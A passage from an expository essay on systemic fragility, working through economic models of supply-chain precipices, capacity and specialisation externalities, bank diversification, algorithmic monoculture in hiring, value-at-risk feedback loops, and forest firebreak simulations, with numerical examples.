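*P* is the firm's chance of being able to produce, *g*(*r*) is the gross profit it makes if it does, and *c*(*y*)/κ is the cost of strengthening its links by *y*. A higher κ means that reliability costs less relative to what production earns. *g* falls as *r* rises, because a firm earns less when more of its competitors are also producing. The firm goes on investing until the last bit of extra strength costs as much as it brings in:

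κ · *g*(*r*) · *mnr*(1 − *xr*)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ⁻¹ = *c*′(*y*).

The long factor after *g*(*r*) is how much *P* rises when the firm's own links become slightly stronger.

Elliott and colleagues look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own. If there are several, they take the one with the highest welfare. Deep networks have three regimes. When κ is low, nobody invests and almost nothing gets made. When κ is high, links are stronger than the threshold and a small shock does little harm. Across a range of κ between these, firms invest just enough to put the network on the precipice. The proof covers products with three or more essential inputs, and numerical exercises suggest that the result also holds for two.

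Surprisingly, a whole range of values of κ leads to the threshold. Suppose κ rises a little, so that every firm wants stronger links. Near the threshold, a tiny strengthening across the network lets many more suppliers produce. Each firm then has less reason to invest, because one working link per input is more likely to be enough and because it faces more competitors. Links therefore end up only slightly stronger, which raises output but adds almost nothing to the margin of safety.

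For example, suppose each firm needs three essential inputs, has two potential suppliers for each, and earns a gross profit of 1 − *r*/2, so that it earns half as much when all other firms produce as when none do. The threshold is then *x* = 0.904, and the fragile range runs from some value of κ to about 1.38 times that value. This ratio is the same for any cost function the theorem allows, because firms at both ends of the range face the same marginal cost. Across the range, the share of firms producing rises from 68% to 88%, while link strength stays at 0.904. Someone tracking only output would see it rise steadily, even though a slight common shock anywhere in the range would stop production.

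A planner who chose *x* for everyone would never stop at the threshold. Just below it, the planner would be paying for links that produce nothing, and would do better to spend nothing. Just above it, a small increase in strength raises production a lot. With two inputs and two suppliers, raising *x* from 0.844 to 0.86 lifts the share producing from 79% to 90%. As *x* approaches the threshold from above, the gain per unit of strength grows without limit but the cost per unit doesn't, so a planner just above the threshold always does better to raise *x* further. The planner's network is therefore both more efficient and more robust than one on the precipice. It withstands the shock, and it produces more in ordinary times, with the extra output worth more than the extra spending.

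Private firms fall short of this because they ignore part of the benefit. Consumers value the output at more than they pay, and a reliable firm helps its customers, and their customers, to produce. A firm also has one motive to invest too much, because it takes sales from rivals when it can produce. Elliott and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium with production, the neglected benefits outweigh this motive, so links are weaker than they should be.

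The network can stay on the precipice even if firms assign the shock a modest probability, because each firm would rather the others paid for the extra reliability. The result also holds when new firms can enter. High profits attract them, and the added competition lowers profits and weakens investment until the network reaches the precipice.

The theorem shows that the fragile range exists, but not how many actual networks fall within it. An economy made up of many separate networks would lose only those on the precipice, at least at first. But the surviving networks may buy goods from the collapsed ones on ordinary markets, and higher prices for those goods could push some survivors to the precipice too. Networks also have a weakest-link property. If one product is on the precipice, so is every product that depends on it, directly or through other products.

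### Delegates who undervalue reliability

The owners in this model make their own decisions. Elliott and colleagues say the model would also apply inside an organisation where agency problems are significant and different people make separate decisions about robustness. They don't work out what effect an agency gap would have, but the firms' investment condition supports an inference about it.

Suppose each firm's delegate chooses *y*, and the delegate's score includes the full cost of stronger links but only a share λ of the profit the firm makes by being able to produce. A purchasing manager who expects to change jobs before the next disruption is in roughly this position. The share λ multiplies the left-hand side of the condition. Since λ and κ appear only as a product, a delegate with λ = 0.8 invests exactly as much as a faithful delegate in a firm whose κ is 20% lower.

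Neglect of this kind can move a network from the safe regime to the precipice. In the example with three inputs, if κ is 10% above the top of the fragile range, the network is safe when delegates are faithful. It is on the precipice when λ is between about 66% and 91%. Below 66% nobody invests, so the network is poor but not fragile. Moderate neglect is thus more likely than extreme neglect to produce a network that works well until a small shock arrives.

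Each firm in the model is too small to matter by itself, so the inference requires similar neglect in many firms. However, the weakest-link property suggests that one neglectful industry could be enough if others depend on its product. Faithful delegates also do not guarantee safety. If κ is already in the fragile range, giving every delegate a perfect score raises output but leaves the network on the precipice, because the externality remains.

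### Subsidies and emergency measures

A subsidy that pays a share θ of the cost of stronger links counteracts neglect by replacing κ with κ/(1 − θ). If delegates count only 80% of the profit from reliability, a 20% subsidy would exactly offset their neglect.

Small subsidies can be misleading, however, because they can raise production while leaving the network fragile. At the bottom of the fragile range in the example, a 10% subsidy raises the share of firms producing from 68% to 80%, but link strength stays at the threshold. Reaching the safe regime takes a subsidy of more than 27%. Elliott and colleagues add that the subsidy would have to be permanent, because every equilibrium with production in this range is fragile and the network returns to one of them when the subsidy ends.

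They are more optimistic about quick emergency measures. If a shortage of drivers weakens deliveries everywhere, a government can send military drivers, and if port rules are the bottleneck, it can relax them. Such measures work on a fragile network as long as they offset the shock itself and arrive before production stops. If shocks are rare, the prospect of help hardly reduces what firms invest beforehand. But a government has to notice the weakening while it is still small, and a network on the precipice may show no clear sign of it before collapsing.

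Recovery is uncertain too. Firms can't rebuild their links in the months after a shock, and afterwards they face a coordination problem, because no firm gains by investing in links to suppliers that aren't producing. The choice of the best equilibrium assumes that firms solve this problem. If they don't, the network lacks resilience as well as robustness.

### Too little capacity

In the precipice model, firms invest too little in links. Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, find a similar shortfall in production capacity. (They use "resilience" for a network's capacity to meet shocks to supply and demand, which is closer to robustness.)

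A few suppliers sell similar but not identical inputs to many final producers. Each supplier's output is *L*^α *K*^(1 − α), where *K* is capacity that it must install in advance, such as a chip factory, and *L* is the inputs it can adjust at once. If α is one half and *K* is 100, then 100 units of output need an *L* of 100, but 150 units need an *L* of 225. A supplier with little capacity can still meet a rise in demand, but only at a much higher cost.

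A supplier that builds too little capacity bears only part of the total loss. If it builds generously, competition makes it pass part of the cost savings on to customers. If it builds too little, the resulting scarcity lets it raise prices and protect its margin. Suppliers anticipate this and underbuild. The result depends on market power and on firms being unable to insure against every possible shock. It doesn't require risk aversion or rare disasters, and it holds even if suppliers can always meet demand at some price.

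Capponi and colleagues don't claim that more capacity is always better, since even their planner leaves some shocks uncovered because capacity for every contingency would cost more than it was worth. Their result also concerns the level of capacity, not fragility in the sense of sensitivity to small shocks. In an extension with rare disasters, the network copes well with small and moderate shocks and breaks down only under large ones, so it has a serious weakness but isn't fragile in this sense.

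Capponi and colleagues also qualify the idea that spot markets remove the danger. In Elliott and colleagues' comparison, every order goes to a functioning supplier that can deliver any amount. When capacity is scarce and suppliers must build it in advance, heavy reliance on spot purchases makes the shortfall worse, because suppliers have fewer guaranteed orders to justify building. They therefore propose incentives for ordering in advance, alongside direct subsidies for capacity and measures to increase competition.

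In Acemoglu and Tahbaz-Salehi's model, as Capponi and colleagues describe it, shocks to productivity change how firms share the gains from trade and which of them fail, and disruptions then amplify the original shock. Elliott and colleagues add that each firm in the model relies on one failure-prone custom supplier. The model is therefore mainly about firms failing, whereas in the precipice model a firm stops producing only because its inputs don't arrive.

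### Too much specialisation

Capacity and reliable links help firms keep working through a shock. *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains* (Ferrari and Pesaresi, 2026) studies resilience in its usual sense of recovery, which it defines as the probability that production restarts in a given period after a disruption.

A supplier decides how specialised to make its product. A battery maker, for instance, can design a battery that is ideal for a few expensive car models, or a less valuable one that fits most cars. More specialisation makes each sale worth more but leaves fewer compatible buyers. Each final producer needs *N* different inputs and meets only a few suppliers at a time. If it can't find a compatible supplier for even one input, it produces nothing.

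In a simplified version of their two-supplier example, a buyer needs two inputs and meets one supplier of each. An input with specialisation *s*, between 0 and 1, fits the buyer with probability 1 − *s* and adds value *s* if it fits. Each supplier captures the value of its own input, so it chooses *s* to maximise (1 − *s*)*s*, which gives *s* = 1/2. But when one input doesn't fit, the other supplier also loses its sale. If both suppliers choose the same *s*, the total expected value is (1 − *s*)² · 2*s*, which is highest at *s* = 1/3.

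| | Suppliers choose for themselves (*s* = 1/2) | Best for both together (*s* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the finished product | 1 | 0.67 |
| Chance that both inputs fit | 25% | 44% |
| Average value, counting failures | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Average number of periods to replace both suppliers | 4 | 2.25 |

Left to themselves, the suppliers create a chain that is worth 50% more when it works, but takes nearly twice as long to restart and is worth less on average. Unlike the precipice model, this one involves a trade-off, since greater resilience means lower productivity in normal times. If buyers needed only one input, the suppliers would make the best choice, both here and in Ferrari and Pesaresi's general one-period model.

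In their longer-run model, specialised products also leave more buyers still searching, which helps other suppliers find customers. No supplier takes this benefit into account, so by itself it would lead to too little specialisation. When products need several inputs, however, the harm to makers of the other inputs outweighs this benefit, so there is still too much specialisation.

Ferrari and Pesaresi propose a lump-sum payment to final producers that are operating. These producers can then offer more for each input, so suppliers lose more from a missed sale and specialise less. They concede that taxing households to pay profitable firms may be politically impossible. As an alternative, they suggest compatibility standards, such as the EU's rule on USB-C chargers. Standards improve welfare in the model and need no public money, but the regulator has to decide how much variety to give up.

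### When firms invest too much

A firm profits from being able to produce when its competitors can't, which can lead it to spend more on reliability than the extra supply is worth. Suppose two factories can each serve a whole market, buyers value a year's supply at 10 and pay the full amount, and the factories split sales when both work. One factory works in 90% of years. If the other makes sure it works too, it gains 10 in the years when its rival is down and 5 in the rest, or 5.5 a year on average. Society gains only in the years when the rival is down, or 1 a year on average. Any safeguard that costs between 1 and 5.5 a year is therefore profitable for the factory but wasteful overall.

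The example leaves out the benefits to consumers and to firms further along the chain that dominate in the precipice model. *Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains* (Grossman, Helpman and Sabal, 2023) includes forces in both directions. Its supply chains can have any number of tiers. Every firm may suffer a disaster that stops its production, and can spend money to make this less likely. The paper calls this investing in resilience, but in the terms used here it is robustness. A firm can also pay to form links with more suppliers in the tier above. Pairs of firms negotiate prices and quantities. A firm can partly replace one input with another, so the loss of a single supplier lowers its output without stopping it.

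A more reliable firm benefits others in its own network and takes business from firms in competing networks. Negotiated prices also include a markup over cost, so customers at every tier buy too little. Grossman and colleagues show that if the government first corrects this underbuying with the right subsidies for input purchases, the wider gains and losses from reliability cancel exactly. The benefit to the firm's immediate customers remains, which is a reason to subsidise reliability. But the purchase subsidies also raise the profit from staying in operation above its value to society, which is a reason to tax reliability. If the purchase subsidies are large enough, the best policy is to tax what a firm in the middle of the chain spends to avoid disruption.

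Policy causes this over-investment, so it doesn't show that firms overspend when left alone. But a government that already subsidises purchases should check what firms already gain from staying open before it adds a reliability subsidy. Purchase subsidies may be politically unpopular. If the government can't use them, the best reliability subsidy depends on conditions along the whole chain. It should be larger further upstream, provided buyers' bargaining power doesn't increase towards the consumer.

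### Where the models disagree

| Model | Main assumptions | Direction of error | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott and colleagues | Several essential inputs, tailored links, deep chains | Links too weak, and on the precipice for a range of κ | Large, permanent subsidies or higher profits; quick emergency measures |
| Capponi and colleagues | Few suppliers, capacity built in advance, incomplete insurance | Too little capacity | Capacity subsidies, advance orders, more competition |
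| Ferrari and Pesaresi | Several essential inputs, slow search for compatible suppliers | Too much specialisation, slow recovery | Payments to active final producers, compatibility standards |
| Grossman and colleagues | Many tiers, negotiated prices, partly replaceable inputs | Varies with markups and existing subsidies | Purchase subsidies, with a subsidy or tax on reliability |

The models differ most on competition. Capponi and colleagues favour more competition, because a supplier with few rivals profits from scarcity. Elliott and colleagues suggest that stronger patents or other limits on competition could move a network away from the precipice, because higher profits give firms more reason to keep their links working. Each argument is valid under its assumptions, so the right policy depends on why a particular market underinvests.

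Computer chips seem closer to the first case, since they require heavy investment in advance, while generic injectable drugs seem closer to the second. Elliott and colleagues expect the most risk in industries with low margins and few suppliers, and many of these drugs have both. Higher margins for their makers would probably do more to prevent shortages than more price competition, but hospitals would then pay more in every year without a shortage.

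## Theory: many agents that make the same choice

In the supply-chain models, trouble spreads because firms need one another's products. Parties that never trade can also fail together if they make the same choice, as the hundred hospitals did when they all switched to the cheaper plant. That switch left each hospital's own risk unchanged. A shared choice can make each bank safer and still make it more likely that all the banks fail at once.

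### Banks that hold the same portfolio

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that diversification lowers each bank's chance of failure but makes a systemic crisis, in which banks fail together, more likely. This qualifies the usual view that diversification makes the financial system more stable.

Suppose there are two banks and two assets. In any year, each asset has an 8% chance of a moderate loss and a 2% chance of a severe one, independently of the other asset. A bank fails if it bears a full moderate loss or half of a severe one. If the banks hold different assets, each fails in 10% of years, and both fail in 1% of years (0.10 × 0.10).

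Now suppose both banks split their money evenly between the assets. A moderate loss on one asset no longer sinks a bank, because the bank bears only half of it. Either of two things still can:

- At least one asset has a severe loss. The chance of this is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%.
- Both assets have a moderate loss. The chance of this is 0.08², or 0.64%.

Each bank therefore fails in 4.6% of years, less than half as often as before. But the two portfolios are now identical, so the banks always fail together, and the chance that both fail in a given year has risen from 1% to 4.6%.

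Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse two failures are than one. If one failure costs society 1 and a double failure costs *c*, the average yearly cost is 0.18 + 0.01*c* with separate assets and 0.046*c* with even splits. The even split is worse only if *c* is more than 5. That is a demanding condition, but it could hold because a surviving bank can take on a failed bank's customers and buy its loans, which is impossible if both fail.

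Wagner finds that when a systemic crisis has costs beyond those of the individual failures, full diversification is no longer best, and the best degree may be arbitrarily low. The same analysis applies to banks that insure one another and to financial systems that integrate. *Inefficient Diversification* makes a related argument based on the cost of liquidating assets. Each bank has a reason to diversify, but diversification may make joint failures more likely, which harms risk-averse depositors. In both cases the harm is an externality.

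An even split isn't the only way to diversify. Suppose a severe loss is exactly twice a moderate one, and a bank puts 60% of its money in one asset and 40% in the other. A severe loss on the smaller holding alone no longer sinks it. The bank fails if its main asset has a severe loss (2%), or if its main asset has a moderate loss and the other asset has a loss of either kind (0.08 × 0.10, or 0.8%). Its own risk is 2.8% whichever asset it favours. The risk of a double failure, however, depends on whether the other bank favours the same one:

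| Arrangement | Each bank fails | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Both split evenly | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Both put 60% in the same asset | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Each puts 60% in a different asset | 2.8% | 1% | 4.6% |

In the last row, the banks get most of the benefit of diversification, and double failures are no more common than with separate assets. Society should prefer this row to the third whenever a double failure does more than twice as much harm as a single one. It makes the system more robust without making either bank less safe. But neither bank has a reason to choose it, and if one asset pays slightly more, both will favour that one.

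### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Employers may use the same hiring tool, much as banks may hold the same portfolio. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows that value. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those at the other firm, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

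Their theorem depends on two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position**: when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking.
- **Preference for weaker competition**: the firm that hires second does better on average if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking, since a good candidate is then more likely to be left.

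If both hold, then however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt, whatever the other firm does. But both firms would hire better people on average if they both kept their evaluators than if they both adopted the algorithm.

To see why, suppose first that the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the evaluators. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then prefers to keep its evaluator, because if it hires second, it would rather have the top remaining name on a fresh list than the second name on the rival's list. If the algorithm were almost perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so when both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as it would with an evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm with an evaluator does better when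 its rival also has an evaluator. Both firms are therefore better off with evaluators than with the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than at that point, which is enough to make both firms adopt it.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. With a human evaluator, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely, a pattern that statisticians call the Mallows model. The evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. With the algorithm, each wrong pair makes a ranking 0.46 times as likely, and the best candidate comes first 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows:

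| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns. Both firms adopt it, and each ends up with 6.18 instead of 6.21.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to *Braess's paradox*, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968 and in which a new road can slow every driver down. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes, each with a narrow road and a motorway. Each motorway always takes 25 minutes, and a narrow road takes one minute for every 50 drivers on it. The drivers divide evenly, so each trip takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes. The city then builds an instant link that lets drivers use both narrow roads and neither motorway. Even with everybody on it, a narrow road takes only 20 minutes, so every driver prefers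 it to a motorway. All 1,000 now use both narrow roads, and each trip takes 40 minutes. No single driver can save time by going back to a motorway. In hiring, the algorithm is like the new link, because each firm is right to use it but both end up worse off.

The loss in the hiring example is only about half a percent, and it arises only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, one of the firms would keep its evaluator, and above it, both firms would be better off than before the algorithm existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with normally distributed errors in which the loss is about 4%, and one with three firms in which average quality falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Larger losses are possible. Some hires cost more than they produce, and in some versions of the model the total value of the hires turns from positive to negative.

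The conditions hold for every set of candidates under the Mallows model, but they can fail under other models. With fifteen candidates and errors that are more often extreme, a firm may do better to share its rival's ranking than to use an equally accurate one of its own. Under another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and each firm should use the most accurate one available.

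Kleinberg and Raghavan stress that none of this requires a shock. Their result therefore concerns low average output and doesn't establish fragility. But a shared algorithm adds a common point of failure. If a faulty update reversed the algorithm's list in the example, two firms using it would miss the candidate it would otherwise have ranked first, and the average value of a hire would fall from 6.18 to about 3.8. Two firms with their own evaluators would not be affected.

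### How much harm a shared algorithm does

Later models put limits on the damage. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) allow any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings (this is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper). They prove that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as any equilibrium, provided that no candidate has negative value and that the rankings are reasonable. A ranking is reasonable if, given the positions of all the other candidates, it is at least as likely to put the better of two candidates ahead as behind.

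The proof compares the people firms hire in the best arrangement with those they hire in equilibrium. If at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from people whom other firms hire first in equilibrium, then the equilibrium is worth at least half as much as the best arrangement. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when the firms' turns come, and each firm could get its share by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the firms together must already get at least that much.

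Kleinberg and colleagues call this answer reassuring. The guarantee is fairly weak, since it allows a loss of half the total, but the worst cases are contrived, and the losses in the earlier paper's examples are far smaller.

The guarantee fails if rankings can be arbitrarily bad. In one deliberately unrealistic example, a shared algorithm always ranks a good candidate first, then all the worthless ones, and only then several useful candidates and one who is far better than its first choice. Each of ten firms adopts the algorithm for the chance of choosing first, and together they hire people worth 10. If they all used their own evaluators, the total would be more than five times as high. If the bias is milder, so that the correct order of any two candidates is always at least 80% as likely as the wrong order, the best arrangement is worth at most about 2.6 times the equilibrium.

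In these models, applicants take any job they are offered. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), they accept their favourite offer. The model has many firms with a fixed total number of places, and each firm sees a noisy estimate of every applicant's value. The paper compares *monoculture*, in which all firms share one estimate of each applicant, with *polyculture*, in which each firm makes its own.

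Firms do worse under monoculture, and the gap grows with the number of firms. In one of the paper's illustrations, firms have places for half the applicants, true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the error in each estimate is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. With one shared estimate, an applicant's chance of a job equals their percentile, so someone better than 90% of the others still has a 10% chance of not being hired. The average value of those hired is 0.67, however many firms there are. With independent estimates, it approaches the best possible average of 0.75 as the number of firms grows.

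Polyculture does so well because an applicant needs only one firm to give a high enough estimate. Suppose a weaker applicant has a 25% chance of beating a stronger one on a single estimate with this kind of error. If each of 25 firms makes its own estimate, the chance that the weaker applicant has the higher *best* estimate is less than one in 5,000. Together, the firms sort people much more accurately than any one firm could, without sharing any information. With enough firms, this can outweigh even a large accuracy advantage for the shared algorithm, though the result requires extreme errors to be rare.

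Applicants, however, do better on average under monoculture. Someone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them, so in the theoretical model everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. The number of places is fixed, so the same number of people go without a job in both systems, contrary to the common belief that a shared algorithm must shut more people out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also questions that belief, though it argues that separate algorithms yield better information if the shared one is only as good as each of them. Some strong applicants do lose under monoculture, because one unlucky estimate rules them out at every firm.

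Monoculture is also more robust to differences in how many applications people submit, because extra applications bring no advantage. Under polyculture, each further application gives an applicant another chance of a lucky estimate, so people who can submit many applications displace better candidates who can't. Peng and Garg's simulations with more realistic preferences are consistent with all these results.

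The fixed number of places matters for fragility. A university will usually fill its places whatever its algorithm's output, so an error changes who gets in but not how many. Lenders have no such quota, so if they all used one credit model and it suddenly became too strict, total lending would fall.

### Shared limits on risk

In the banking example, the losses come from outside and the banks' choices only determine who bears them. Traders' choices can also make the loss larger. Many financial firms limit their *value at risk*, an estimate, usually based on past prices, of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. A trader under such a limit is a delegate whose proxy for safety leaves out what happens if everyone else sells at the same time.

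Suppose many firms each hold 100 of the same asset. Each has 10 of its own capital and has borrowed the rest. The limit requires that a bad day's loss not exceed the firm's capital, and the firm's model puts a bad day's loss at 10% of its holdings, so the firm is exactly at its limit. The feedback then works like this:

1. The price falls by 2%. The firm's holdings are now worth 98, and its capital is 8.
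2. The fall enters the data, and the model raises its estimate of a bad day's loss from 10% to, say, 11%.
3. The firm may now hold only 8/0.11, or about 73, so it has to sell about 25, roughly a quarter of what it has.
4. The other firms have the same limit and similar data, so they sell too. Their sales lower the price again, which brings every firm back to the first step.

When only one firm sells, the limit works as intended, because selling protects the firm's remaining capital and hardly moves the price. When all the firms sell, the result depends on how far the price falls in step 4. If it falls by much less than the original 2%, each round is smaller than the last and the decline eventually stops. If it falls by more, the decline can continue until firms run out of capital, other buyers enter the market or regulators relax the limits.

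Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, describe this pattern in crises. As prices fall, measured risk rises, so firms cut their exposures further, which harms others in the market. Elsewhere, Danielsson and colleagues attribute a large part of market volatility to this kind of feedback, which they call *endogenous risk*. The system itself produces much of the movement that follows an outside disturbance.

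In *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin simulate a market in which traders widely adopt such limits and compare it with one in which they don't. The limits lead to lower prices, deeper and longer troughs, and more volatility. This is fragility in the strict sense, and it matches the fourth step of the argument more closely than either the banks or the employers do. A simulation can't establish how often real markets get close to this point. The losses of computer-driven funds in August 2007 and the British pension funds' sales of government bonds in 2022, both described below, are better evidence on that.

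Calm periods make the problem worse. If steady prices bring the estimate down to 8%, a firm with capital of 10 may hold 125. Every firm then has less capital relative to its holdings just when estimated risk is lowest.

### What it takes for choices to coincide

In each of these models, the agents have similar objectives. A trader with a daily risk limit has to sell after a sharp fall, but an investor with no debts and no such limit can buy. If enough of the market belongs to investors who can buy, the feedback stops early. Similar objectives aren't enough to make agents choose the same thing, since two banks that both want to minimise their risk can still favour different assets.

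Agents also need similar information to make similar choices, and that information may come from a shared tool. Using even a few independent tools makes it much less likely that most firms fail together. Suppose each tool fails in 2% of years. If every firm uses the same tool, all the firms fail together in 2% of years. If the firms divide evenly among three independent tools, most of them fail together in about 0.12% of years, and with five tools, in less than 0.01%.

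But different brands of tool may not be independent. If half of each tool's failures come from an error in data that all of them use, all the firms still fail together in at least 1% of years, no matter how many tools there are. The number of vendors in a market is therefore a poor measure of its diversity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that shared vendors link an applicant's results at different employers. Researchers have also begun to measure how often AI models from different developers make the same mistakes, as described below.

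Finally, the agents must have little to gain from choosing differently. Crowding can make a different choice better. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies firms that all see the same score for each applicant, the applicant's chance of passing an interview. Suppose each of two firms can interview one person, and anyone who passes at one firm would pass at the other. If both interview an applicant with a score of 0.9, each has a 45% chance of making the hire. If one firm switches to an applicant with a score of 0.6, its own chance rises to 60%, and the average total number of hires rises from 0.9 to 1.5.

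In the full model, firms may interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skip the second tenth to avoid competition. Firms that share an algorithm therefore don't have to choose the same applicants. When there are many firms with few interviews each, the equilibrium is close to the best possible outcome, and far better than if every firm pursued the top scores. But firms have to know which applicants the others are interviewing. Baek and colleagues find that even in a simplified case, a firm would need hundreds of past observations to work this out from its own records. They recommend that hiring platforms publish how many firms are interviewing each applicant.

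A bank that holds the same assets as its rivals may not notice the crowding until they all try to sell. It may even gain from the similarity if governments rescue banks only when many fail at once, because it is more likely to be rescued if its rivals fail too. Similarly, a fund manager whose employer compares results with those of other funds is much less likely to be dismissed for losing money when the other funds have also lost it.

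A regulator could create the missing reward, for instance by requiring more capital from banks whose portfolios closely resemble those of other banks. In the example with 60/40 portfolios, a tiny charge would be enough, because a bank's own risk is the same whichever asset it favours. If one option is much better for everybody, such as a far more accurate algorithm, the charge would have to be large, and the loss of accuracy might do more harm than the joint failures that the charge prevented would have done.

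## Simulations of systems tuned for efficiency

The theories so far attribute fragility to an omitted attribute, an externality or a shared choice. A system can also be fragile because its designer prepared it for the wrong shocks. For example, a hospital buyer may hold just enough stock to last through the longest supply interruption of the past ten years, and still run out during a longer one.

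### A forest planted for the highest yield

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, simulate a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each either empty or holding one tree. A single spark hits one site. Some sites are more likely to be hit than others, and the forester knows the probabilities. If the spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of sites that still have a tree afterwards, averaged over all possible sparks.

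If the forester plants at random on a large grid, the yield rises with the number of trees until they cover about 59% of the sites. Beyond that, more and more of the trees belong to one connected cluster, which a single spark can destroy. Carlson and Doyle instead add trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most. This leaves lines of empty sites that work as firebreaks, and the yield exceeds 90%. The tuned forest is both more efficient and more robust than the random one, since it holds more trees and loses fewer of them to the expected sparks.

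They call this state *highly optimised tolerance*. A system in this state copes well with the hazards its designer had in mind but is very sensitive to other hazards and to design flaws.

Losses are very uneven even when sparks fall as expected. Firebreaks take up land, so the forester puts most of them where sparks are common. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) works out the best arrangement for a continuous version of the forest. The best size for a patch of connected trees is proportional to *p*^(−2/3), where *p* is the local density of sparks, so patches should be 100 times as large where sparks are 1,000 times as rare. These large patches seldom burn, but they cause heavy losses when they do. If the sparks follow a bell-shaped distribution, the sizes of fires follow a *power law*, in which fires at least 100 times as large are 1,000 times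 as rare.

*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle's generalised model produces a power law in losses only because they assume three other power laws. The objection doesn't apply to the forest model, where Newman and colleagues derive the power law from the geometry of firebreaks. But that model doesn't match real forests well. In the data that Newman and colleagues cite, fires at least 100 times as large are only about 10 times as rare. Carlson and Doyle say that the model doesn't realistically represent any specific system, and they consider the power law less important than the sensitivity.

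### Sparks in unexpected places

A simplified example shows how large this sensitivity can be. Suppose a forest has two equal halves, and sparks are 1,000 times as common in the first half as in the second. In the tuned design, each patch covers 0.1% of the forest in the first half and 10% in the second. The forester could instead use the same total length of firebreak to limit every patch to 1% of the forest, or to make all patches the same size.

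| Design | Patches in first half | Patches in second half | Average loss, expected sparks | Average loss, sparks equally common everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the expected sparks | 0.1% | 10% | 0.11% | 5.05% |
| No patch above 1% | 0.16% | 1% | 0.16% | 0.58% |
| Equal patches | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

The tuned forest loses a third as much as the forest with equal patches if the forester is right about where sparks fall, but fifteen times as much if sparks turn out to be equally common everywhere. Even if only 1% of the sparks move from the first half to the second, the tuned forest's average loss nearly doubles, from 0.11% to 0.21%, though it still keeps almost all its trees.

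Carlson and Doyle find the same pattern in simulated forests. When uniformly distributed sparks hit a forest tuned for a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets fire spread to the next patch, whereas one extra tree in a random forest doesn't change the distribution of fires.

One designer makes all these decisions, and the designer's objective omits no goals, but the designer's model of shocks is incomplete. Firebreaks aren't an omitted attribute, because the yield already includes the trees they save. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes therefore doesn't explain this kind of fragility, and adding goals to the objective wouldn't necessarily remove it.

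The result assumes that firebreaks take up a substantial share of the land. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* points out that on a very large grid they take up almost none. On a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 sites, placing a firebreak every 200 sites in each direction uses about 1% of the land and limits any fire to 0.04% of the forest. The yield is then close to 99% wherever the sparks fall. On the 32 by 32 grid, a forest of nine equal squares yields only about 79% under uniform sparks. A designer therefore has a strong reason to tune a system closely to the expected shocks only when protection is scarce.

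### Adding risk aversion to the objective

A forester who maximises average yield will accept a rare disaster if gains elsewhere make up for it. Newman and colleagues replace the yield with a measure of satisfaction, (1 − *s*)^α/α, where *s* is the share of the forest that burns. Setting α to 1 is equivalent to maximising average yield, and lower values give more weight to large losses. For example, losing half the forest is five times as bad as losing a tenth of it when α is 1, but about nineteen times as bad when α is −3.

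On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, this change costs very little:

| Objective | Mean yield |
|---|---|
| Average yield (α = 1) | 0.904 |
| Risk-averse (α = −3) | 0.900 |
| More risk-averse (α = −5) | 0.888 |

The risk-averse designs make the largest fires much rarer and eliminate total losses. Newman and colleagues conjecture that these designs should also be less vulnerable to gaps in firebreaks and unexpected sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. They don't test this, but the two-halves example is consistent with it. Limiting patches to 1% raises the average loss by 0.05 percentage points if the sparks fall as expected, but reduces it by more than four percentage points if they become uniform.

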